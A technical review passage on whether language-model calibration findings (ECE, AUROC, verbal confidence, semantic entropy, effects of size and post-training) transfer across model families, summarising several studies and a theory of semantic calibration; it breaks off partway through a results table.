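# Whether calibration findings transfer across model families and scales

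## What calibration is and which early findings are in question

A language model writes text piece by piece, assigning a probability to every piece that could come next. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so users need another way to judge when to trust it. They can use the model's confidence if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct. The idea is much older than language models. Weather forecasters wanted to know whether it rained on about 70% of the days for which they had forecast a 70% chance of rain, and in 1950 Glenn Brier published a score for such forecasts that is still in use.

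The main practical use of calibrated confidence is deferral, in which a system declines a question or passes it to a person when confidence falls below a threshold. This works only if a given confidence level corresponds to the same accuracy on the deployed model as on the tested one. Most of the commonly repeated claims about calibration come from six studies from 2022 to 2024. The claims are that larger models are better calibrated, that training a model to be a helpful assistant damages its calibration, that asking a chatbot how sure it is works better than expected although the figure it gives is too high, and that disagreement among repeated answers to the same question reveals invented answers. Each claim rests on a few question sets and a few models, all since superseded. It is unclear how many of the claims hold for other subjects, training methods, and model families (models from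 one developer that share design and training data and differ mainly in size or version).

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model has answered N questions. Write pᵢ for its confidence in answer i, and cᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual measure of calibration. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compares the mean confidence in each bin k with the share of right answers there:

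ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) · |accₖ − confₖ|

where nₖ is the number of answers in the bin. Zero is perfect. The Brier score does without bins and averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) · Σᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower is again better, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Discrimination is a separate matter: how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever the numbers themselves may be. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simpler meaning than its name. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, with confidences p⁺ and p⁻. Then

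AUROC = Pr(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ · Pr(p⁺ = p⁻)

so that 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing.

These measures can give very different results for the same model. For example, suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 90% confidence every time, and gets 60 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of answers is tied. If the model gave 60% confidence every time instead, the ECE would drop to 0, which is perfect calibration, but the AUROC would still be 0.5. The Brier score would fall from 0.33 to 0.24, and the difference of 0.09 is the square of the original gap between confidence and accuracy. Someone who knew only the model's overall success rate would also score 0.24. The relabelled model would still be useless for deferral, because any confidence threshold would accept either all of its answers or none.

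The reverse case is just as easy to build. Let the model give 99% to each of its 60 right answers and 98% to each of its 40 wrong ones. The AUROC is a perfect 1, and a threshold between the two values would catch every error, yet the ECE is about 0.39. AUROC depends only on order, so no relabelling that preserves the order can change it. ECE is all about the labels. (Authors also differ in how they draw the bins, and some square the gaps, so ECE values from different papers are only roughly comparable.)

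### Token probability, verbal confidence and semantic entropy

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three main ways. The most direct is token probability. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before. This is simplest in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) extended it to free answers with a method called P(True). They showed the model a question with an answer it had produced, asked whether the answer was true or false, and measured the probability it gave to "true".

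Verbal confidence is the confidence expressed in a model's output, as a number ("85%") or in hedging words ("very likely"). Measuring it requires no access to the model's internals, which made it attractive once the leading developers sold their models through interfaces that returned little besides text.

Semantic uncertainty comes from asking the same question several times. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, started from a defect of token probability: a model that hesitates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" spreads its probability over two strings, though there is nothing it is unsure of in any sense a user cares about. Their remedy has three steps. Sample several answers to a question x; group together answers that mean the same, counting two answers as equivalent if each implies the other in the context of the question (a smaller language model makes this judgement);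 then compute the entropy over the groups c in place of the strings:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) · log P(c|x)

where P(c|x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version for models that do not reveal token probabilities. It simply counts the share of samples in each group.

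Take ten sampled answers to "Which river flows through Vienna?" Four read "The Danube", two "Danube", one "It is the Danube", two "The Rhine" and one "The Elbe". Over the five distinct strings the entropy is 1.47 (in natural logarithms). Grouped by meaning, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 · ln 0.7 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 + 0.1 · ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Ten answers with ten different meanings would give an entropy of 2.30. Ten versions of "the Danube" would give 0, and so would ten versions of "the Rhine". The method therefore cannot distinguish consistently correct answers from consistently wrong ones. Entropy can rank answers, which is enough to compute an AUROC, but it is not a probability and must be converted into a confidence before ECE can be computed. A common substitute is the share of samples in the largest group, here 70%.

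### Levels, rankings and fitted corrections

The test for whether a finding generalises depends on the kind of finding. "Language models are overconfident" is a claim about a level. It transfers if a new model's confidence also exceeds its accuracy, and by roughly the same amount if the original claim gave a figure. "Larger models are better calibrated" and "sampling beats asking" are claims about a direction or a ranking. Such claims can hold even if every number changes, as long as the order stays the same, but a change in either of the two things being compared can overturn them.

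A fitted correction needs the closest match between models to transfer. It is a number estimated on one model and one set of questions, such as a deferral threshold of 0.7 or a temperature. Temperature scaling raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. With T = 2.5, a model that puts 95% on one of two options and 5% on the other ends up with about 76% and 24%. If the new model is overconfident to a different degree, the same T leaves it miscalibrated, perhaps underconfident, even though the general finding that models are overconfident and the ranking of the answers have both carried over.

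### Token probabilities, size and post-training

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied four base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a varied collection of tasks, and MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, the largest model's probabilities matched its success rates well, and calibration improved with size in almost every case. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved it further. However, good calibration required labelling the options with letters and showing them to the model before it chose. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too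 rarely.

Larger models are also right more often, which by itself leaves less room for overconfidence, so calibration can seem to improve with size when only accuracy has improved. Kadavath and colleagues saw no relation between accuracy and calibration across the BIG-Bench tasks, which partly answers this concern.

Their P(True) experiments covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, story completion and short programming tasks. With no examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, it became reasonably calibrated, and the answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, which is the basis for the much-cited finding that self-evaluation improves as models grow.

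The same paper includes an early test of transfer, with mixed results. The researchers used only trivia questions to train the 52-billion-parameter model to predict, before answering, whether it would answer correctly. On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.86. On arithmetic, the AUROC rose to 0.93, but the Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.04 for a version whose training had included arithmetic. The model could still rank arithmetic questions by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but the probabilities it gave were inaccurate. Both the ranking and the probabilities were poor on story completion, where the AUROC fell to 0.61 and the Brier score was 0.43, much worse than if the model had always predicted 50%.

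Few people use base models directly. Developers first put them through post-training, which teaches them to follow requests. This often involves reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and training raises the probability of the kind they prefer. RLHF can be expected to harm calibration because it rewards a model for concentrating probability on the preferred output, whereas training on text rewards it for matching the frequencies with which continuations occur. Kadavath and colleagues looked briefly at RLHF versions of their own models and found them badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature, T = 2.5, largely corrected this on three evaluations. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature could correct.

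OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the point famous with a pair of plots. On a subset of MMLU, the base version of GPT-4 assigned probabilities to the lettered options that were close to its success rates. For the post-trained version, the report states, "The post-training hurts calibration significantly." The comparison is clean because both versions came from the same base and faced the same questions, but it covers only one model, one post-training process, one benchmark and one answer format. OpenAI did not test whether adjusting the temperature would have restored calibration.

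Other evidence on post-training was mixed. In the same month, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor GPT-3.5 on questions from the United States medical licensing examination. Where GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The paper suggested that calibration may improve with scale, but two successive products of one company differ in much besides scale. The result is compatible with OpenAI's plots, because a model can be worse calibrated than its own base and still better than its predecessor. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) directly contradicted the claim that post-training hurts calibration. In the Qwen3 family, it found lower ECE and higher AUROC after post-training than before,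 at every size and with all three of the methods it used to measure uncertainty. The claim therefore applies to some pipelines at most.

### Stated confidence: better than feared, or barely informative

Even if post-training distorts a model's probabilities, the model may still be able to state its confidence accurately. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested this on five chat models post-trained with human feedback: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (school science), and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which was written to catch models repeating popular misconceptions. In one condition, the model gave its best guess with a probability. In another, it gave four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers kept the guess with the highest probability. The idea of asking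 for several guesses comes from psychology, where people become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

Tian and colleagues compared verbal confidence with a probability estimated by sampling, because the developers of the closed models did not offer token probabilities. They sampled ten answers, grouped those that meant the same, and used the share of the most common one as the model's probability. This measure is related to semantic uncertainty. The paper is often cited for showing that verbal confidence beats token probability, which is slightly different from what it tested. The table gives, in order, the ECE of the sampled share, of the stated confidence with one guess, and of the stated confidence with four guesses.

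| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

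With one guess, stated confidence has the lower error in 12 of the 15 cases, and the three exceptions are all from Claude models. With four guesses, it has the lower error in 14 cases, and in the other its error is higher by 0.001. The ranking on short factual questions was therefore largely consistent across three developers. The size of the error, however, varied even between question sets. With the same prompt, GPT-4's error was 0.02 on trivia and 0.35 on TruthfulQA.

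The results for discrimination are less favorable. Tian and colleagues measured it by the area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which tracks the accuracy of accepted answers as more are accepted, starting with the most confident. Unlike AUROC, this area also rises with the model's overall accuracy. On TriviaQA, moving from sampling to a single stated confidence lowered the area from 0.87 to 0.79 for Llama 2 and from 0.92 to 0.84 for Claude 1, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Two of the five models thus became better calibrated but worse at ranking their answers, and sampling would have been the better choice for setting a deferral threshold with them.

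Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, reported much less encouraging results a month later. They asked GPT-3, Vicuna 13B, LLaMA 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an answer and a confidence on eight sets of questions covering arithmetic, common sense, symbolic puzzles, law and business ethics. The stated confidences clustered between 80% and 100%, mostly in multiples of five, much as people express confidence. Mean ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 down to 0.18 for GPT-4, and mean AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63, so even the best model's confidence ranked its answers only somewhat better than chance. Xiong and colleagues described this as improvement with capability. However, the five models came from different developers and were trained differently, and the improvement was not consistent, since LLaMA 2 had a higher AUROC than GPT-3.5.

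GPT-3.5 appears in both papers, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07 on trivia in one and 0.66 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the other. Much of the gap comes from the prompt. The basic prompt of Xiong and colleagues asked for the answer without any working, and GPT-3.5 got most of the problems wrong while stating near-certainty. When they told it to reason step by step first, the ECE fell to 0.10, but the AUROC also fell, from 0.65 to 0.55. The model became more accurate and kept stating the same high confidence, so its confidence matched its accuracy more closely but distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well. GPT-4 was an extreme case, and a real instance of the relabelling example above. With step-by-step reasoning, it solved 93.6% of the problems and stated 100% confidence for every one, which gave it a low ECE of 0.064 but no discrimination.

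The two papers conflict less than their abstracts suggest on whether to ask a model for its confidence or to sample several answers and measure their agreement. For GPT-3.5, averaged over five of their question sets, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among five sampled answers gave an ECE of 0.19 and an AUROC of 0.73, while stated confidence over several guesses gave 0.18 and 0.65. The methods were about equally well calibrated, but sampling was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which is roughly what Tian and colleagues had found for Llama 2 and Claude 1. The benefit of sampling varied greatly with the subject. Compared with a single stated confidence with step-by-step reasoning, it raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.93 on the mathematics problems but only from 0.52 to 0.66 on professional law.

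### Disagreement among sampled answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of openly available base models, at 2.7, 6.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. They drew about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and from CoQA, where the model reads a passage and answers questions about it, and sampled ten answers per question. With the largest model, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, better than entropy over strings. Counting the distinct meanings also did fairly well. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.9 distinct meanings when its answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. They reported no Brier scores, explaining that these would require adding up the probability of every possible wording of the right answer. Their finding therefore covers only how well semantic entropy ranks answers, not whether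 confidence levels match accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues applied semantic entropy to post-trained models from three families: LLaMA 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). They tested each model on five question sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real search queries and simple mathematics. Across the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over strings and 0.70 for P(True). Its averages for the separate families and sizes were all between 0.78 and 0.81. Of the six founding studies, this one arguably provides the best test of transfer across families using a single method and a single score. It included GPT-4 only in a small additional test, where the discrete version of semantic entropy detected false statements among 150 claims from 21 GPT-4-written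 biographies better than P(True) did.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues called confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that running the same prompt again may well give a different one. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might name the right variant of a protein on one run and the wrong variant on the next. If the model learned a misconception from its training data, it repeats the same wrong answer every time, and semantic entropy does not flag it. How well the method works on a new model therefore depends on what proportion of that model's errors are arbitrary, which may change as training changes.

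P(True) worked well in Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 paper but did far worse than semantic entropy on OPT. Kuhn and colleagues pointed out that their models were smaller (at most 30 billion parameters, against 52 billion) and that their prompts had room for only ten examples, half as many as Kadavath and colleagues used. In the later comparison, P(True) still trailed but seemed to improve with model size. These results could mean that P(True) needs a large model and a long prompt, but they would fit equally well if it relied on something peculiar to Anthropic's models. Only the first explanation implies that P(True) would work in another family given a large enough model and a long enough prompt.

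The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. In Anthropic's base models, calibration on lettered options improved with size. Semantic entropy's ability to rank answers improved steadily with size in OPT, but barely changed from 7 to 70 billion parameters in the chat models of 2024. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) measured the calibration of base models over the meanings of their sampled answers and found no significant dependence on size. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated.

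## Theory of when calibration should carry over

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and five colleagues at Apple argue that the calibration over meanings found in base models of every size is a by-product of training on text, and they set out the conditions under which it should occur. They prove part of the argument and conjecture the rest. If they are right, one could judge whether calibration will hold on a new model by checking those conditions, without repeating every test on every family.

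### Confidence over meanings

The argument starts from a function B that sorts a model's possible answers to a question into classes. If B sorts by meaning, the classes are the groups used for semantic entropy. Semantic confidence is the probability of the largest class, estimated at 70% in the example of the river through Vienna. The model counts as right if the reference answer falls in that class. A model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where its semantic confidence is 70%, the largest class is right 70% of the time.

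B can sort answers by something other than meaning, such as the letter chosen in a multiple-choice test or the final number in a long calculation. A model may be calibrated for one choice of B and miscalibrated for another. The theory concerns only the largest class. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect the probabilities of all the smaller classes to be right as well, which would be a much stronger property.

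### Calibration as the absence of easy savings

Developers train base models to minimise log-loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some group of questions and right on 60% of them. Its loss could be lower without its learning a single new fact. Multiply the probability of every answer in the largest class by 0.64 and rescale so that everything sums to one. Confidence falls to 60%, and the average loss per question falls by

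0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

The central theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues generalises this example. A model is perfectly calibrated over the classes of B if and only if no reweighting of this kind lowers its loss on the questions being tested. The multiplier may depend on the model's confidence but must be the same for all answers in the largest class. Write the multiplier as eᵗ. At t = 0, the slope of the loss at a given confidence level is confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ at any level, a small change of t in one direction lowers the loss. If they agree at every level, the slope at t = 0 is zero at every level, and because the loss is convex in t, t = 0 minimises it. This argument proves the theorem for any model, any B and any set of questions.

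In an approximate version of the theorem, the possible reduction in loss shrinks roughly with the square of the calibration error. In the example, correcting a gap of 0.10 lowered the loss by 0.023. Correcting a gap of 0.02 at the same confidence would lower it by only about 0.001, so removing the last few points of error does little to reduce the training loss.

The theorem alone does not show that any real model is calibrated. To conclude that, Nakkiran and colleagues also need to assume that if a model could easily learn a reweighting that lowers its loss, it will already have learned it. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) had proposed this assumption for neural networks in general in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* It is plausible because it is weaker than assuming that training finds the best possible model, but nobody has proved it for language models. The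 closest result is a theorem that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, none of those adjustments can lower the loss of a network that minimises loss among somewhat larger networks.

It remains to ask whether the reweighting is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time and never outputs its semantic confidence, so to make "the Danube" less likely as an answer it has to start by adjusting its first token. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the adjustment exactly:

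new p(token) ∝ old p(token) · [1 + (eᵗ − 1) · g]

where g is the probability that the answer will end up in the largest class if it continues from this token. In the Vienna example, the openings "Danube" and "It" always led to the Danube, so g = 1 and the multiplier is the full 0.64. The opening "The" led there in four samples out of seven, so its multiplier is only 0.80. After rescaling, the chances of "The", "Danube" and "It" move from 70, 20 and 10% to 74, 17 and 9%. Applying the same rule to the later tokens brings the total for the Danube to exactly 60%.

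The formula shows that a model that has the values of g needs only a small additional computation to do the reweighting. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove this, but their proof only establishes that a network can represent the computation, not that training would find it. The model must also still compute g. To get the right value at the first token, it must be able to predict how its own answers will divide among meanings before it has written anything.

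These steps lead to the paper's main claim, which its authors call a heuristic. A base model will be semantically calibrated on questions that resemble its training data if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers are distributed over meanings. The model does not need to know which answer is correct.

A model can be calibrated on a mixture of questions while being overconfident in law and underconfident in trivia, because the errors cancel out. For calibration to carry over to each subject, the model must also be able to distinguish the subjects, so that a correction for law alone would be easy to learn. Nakkiran and colleagues think their test sets are distinct enough for this. The condition is harder to meet for groups of questions that differ only in ways the model does not detect.

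### Three predictions and their tests

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from the claim. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Reinforcement learning and preference training can break this calibration because they replace log-loss with another objective. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can also break it, because on a hard problem the model cannot predict its answer before working through the reasoning.

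The researchers tested the predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. (The main text has "Gemini", but the list of models contains only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Google's open models.) The questions came from GSM8K, the competition-style mathematics set OpenMathInstruct-2, TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. They grouped the answers using text matching or another language model, and measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

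Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This supports the idea that calibration applies to the meaning of an answer, since full sentences spread the probability of the same answer over many more strings. The result holds in four model families from four developers, which makes it one of the better candidates for a finding that transfers.

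Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. A simple case shows why rewards can have this effect. Take a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where answer A is right for 60% and answer B for 40%. Log-loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if training pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that answers A with probability q earns on average

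0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The best-paid model says A every time and is fully confident while being right on 60% of the questions.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. If reward depends only on correctness and nothing encourages variety, a model maximizes the objective by putting all its probability on a single correct response. Their proposition states that every optimum has this form, which is too strong, since any split among several correct responses earns the same reward. A model with all its probability on one correct response would be certain and right on the training problem, and therefore calibrated. They argue that the extreme probabilities persist on similar problems with different answers, where the model is certain and wrong.

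Nakkiran and colleagues separated the stages of post-training by comparing three models of one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version fine-tuned to imitate example responses, and that version after further training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the preferred response in each pair. Imitation keeps the log-loss and DPO drops it, so the theory gives a reason to expect harm only from DPO. The DPO model was markedly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This is the most direct evidence for the second prediction, though it comes from a single lineage in which the preference stage also came last. The 2025 abstract attributed the damage to reinforcement learning, while the abstract of the 2026 conference version attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison fits the narrower 2025 wording better.

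With chain of thought, the base models became underconfident in mathematics. Confidence here is the share of samples that give the most common final answer, and the model is right if that answer is right. When a base model works through a school problem 50 times, its correct attempts agree while its mistakes lead to different wrong answers, so the most common answer is nearly always correct even if well under 100% of the samples give it. On the competition-style problems, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03 when they answered directly and 0.20 to 0.23 with chain of thought. A system that used this confidence to decide when to defer would defer too often, which is wasteful but safer than deferring too rarely. Instruction-tuned models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder problems,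 so even the direction of the error did not carry over from one mathematics set to the other.

The most specific test concerns the main claim itself. Nakkiran and colleagues attached a small adapter, a set of extra trainable weights, to Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K questions to output at once the final answer that the original model would have given, right or wrong. The score was the gap between the adapter's distribution of answers and the model's own:

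gap = (log-loss of the adapter on the model's answers) − (semantic entropy of the model)

A gap of zero means that the adapter predicts the model's answers as well as their randomness permits. The 15 points cover five model sizes and three response styles. Where the gap was small, the calibration error was small too. The points with large gaps and large errors were the chain-of-thought cases and the smallest model answering in sentences. Much of the correlation therefore reflects the contrast between reasoning and answering directly, and all the points come from one model family and one set of questions. Still, if the probe proved reliable elsewhere, developers could use it to predict calibration in a new subject without an answer key.

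Other results fit the theory less neatly. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, sampled ten long answers per prompt from instruction-tuned and reasoning models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions. Agreement among the answers was well calibrated across model families, even though the models had been through post-training and reasoned at length. The paper presents this as an extension of Nakkiran and colleagues' finding, but the theory gives no reason to expect calibration under these conditions. The result does not refute the theory, which allows post-training and chain of thought to break calibration but does not require them to. Because the theory allows either outcome, its second and third predictions are hard to prove wrong.

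The two studies also measured different things. In the multiple-choice sets, Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as right or wrong, and they summarised calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. That correlation can be perfect even if every confidence score is 20 points too high. They left out base models because they could not handle the long-form task, so we cannot tell from the study whether post-training had made calibration worse.

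Sampling temperature is another source of disagreement. The theory applies to the probabilities that training produced, at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70–30 split between two one-token answers becomes 84–16, and a calibrated model looks overconfident. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual fixed temperatures gave poorly calibrated semantic confidence in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and that fitting a single temperature improved it. Sampling settings, as well as training, may therefore contribute to the overconfidence reported for sampled answers.

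### Why size might matter for letters and not for meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between calibration error and accuracy among base models that answered directly. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers rarely publish the details of training. Among overconfident models, they saw little effect of capability, except that higher accuracy leaves less room for overconfidence.

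Kadavath and colleagues had found the opposite for lettered options, where calibration improved with size in almost every case. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that the two results concern different notions of calibration, and their theory suggests how both could hold. With lettered options, B returns a letter, so to have a calibrated probability for "C", a model must connect the content of an option with its label, a convention that a small model may have learned badly. With an open question, the model only has to predict its own answer, which even a small model can often do. Size would then matter wherever small models fail one of the theory's conditions, as the 0.5-billion-parameter model did when answering in sentences. Nobody has tested this interpretation by giving the same models the same questions in both formats.

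The older finding may also hold less well for newer models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the probabilities that base models assigned to the answer letters on MMLU, using two sizes from each of three recent families.

| Base models | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 63% → 74% | 0.066 → 0.057 | 0.171 → 0.123 |
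| Qwen3, 4B → 30B | 68% → 81% | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.171 → 0.114 |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 27B | 49% → 73% | 0.062 → 0.103 | 0.197 → 0.142 |

The Brier score improves with size in every family, since larger models are right more often. ECE hardly changes in Llama and Qwen and gets worse in Gemma. Two sizes per family are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't show the steady improvement that Kadavath and colleagues saw.

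### The precedent of image classifiers

Findings about image classifiers changed in a similar way earlier. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of its day were poorly calibrated, unlike those of a decade before. It identified depth, width, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and batch normalization (a method of stabilising training) as important influences on calibration. Many readers concluded that large modern networks are overconfident. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) then found that the newest image models were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less with size and on unfamiliar data than that of earlier models. The 2017 findings therefore applied to one generation of networks rather than to neural networks in general.

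Minderer and colleagues considered architecture a major cause of the difference. Nakkiran and colleagues, following Błasiok and colleagues, instead point to training. Developers of image classifiers care mainly about accuracy and often continue training after the loss on unseen images has begun to rise. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more certain, but its mistakes on new images then add more to the test loss. A simple adjustment to its predictions would lower that loss, so by the theorem the network is miscalibrated. Developers of language models avoid this problem by watching the loss on unseen text and stopping before it rises. Networks trained on so much data that training and test loss stay close together also avoid it.

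If architecture determines calibration, each new design needs fresh tests. If the loss determines it, a new architecture should be as well calibrated as the old one, provided its loss on unseen data could not easily be lower. A familiar architecture could still lose its calibration if developers trained it for too long on too little text. A theorem supports the loss explanation, but neither Nakkiran and colleagues' survey of finished models nor the Mistral comparison varied the length of training to test it.

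### Stated confidence and unfamiliar data

The theory does not cover verbal confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues leave to future work. Log-loss rewards a base model for predicting the number a writer would put in a sentence like "I am 90% sure", but does not directly reward it for choosing a number that matches its own success rate. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that the base models in the table above had ECEs of 0.04 to 0.10 when measured by letter probabilities, but 0.17 to 0.52 when the models had to state a percentage for each answer option in turn. Good calibration over sampled answers is therefore no evidence that a model's stated confidence can be trusted.

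A more basic limit is that a false statement can be a very likely continuation. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that log-loss calibrates a model on the event "this token comes next", which entails nothing about the event "this assertion is true". Grouping answers by meaning does not remove this limit, because the theory still predicts only that confidence will match how often an answer agrees with the reference answers in data like the training data. The difference between agreement and truth is small for trivia and school mathematics, where most written answers are right, but large for TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA, but they expect models to behave differently on it because it does not meet the requirement of resembling the training data.

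Tian and colleagues' results fit that expectation. In all five of their models, confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers was far worse calibrated on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA. These were post-trained chat models, so the theory did not guarantee calibration on either dataset, but post-training alone cannot explain why the same model did so much worse on TruthfulQA.

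## Model size: series within one family

The theory in the previous section covers the probabilities a model assigns, but not whether its stated confidence should become better calibrated as models grow. This can be tested by comparing models of different sizes within one family. They share a developer, a general design and much of their training recipe, so comparing them comes closer to varying size alone than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4, for example.

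### Eleven small models on two tests

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven instruction-tuned models from three open families, all small enough to run on one laptop. Each model answered 1,271 school science questions from ARC-Challenge and 617 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. A single prompt asked for both an answer letter and a whole-number confidence, which Shen divided by 100. The sampling temperature was zero, so the answers were not randomly sampled.

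Before testing, Shen noticed that the correct option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions. A model that always chose A would have scored 100%, and any model that favored the first option would have looked more accurate, and probably better calibrated, than it was. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing A scored 24.8%.

| Model | ARC: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
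|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.531 | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.503 |
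| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.533 | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.538 | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.519 |
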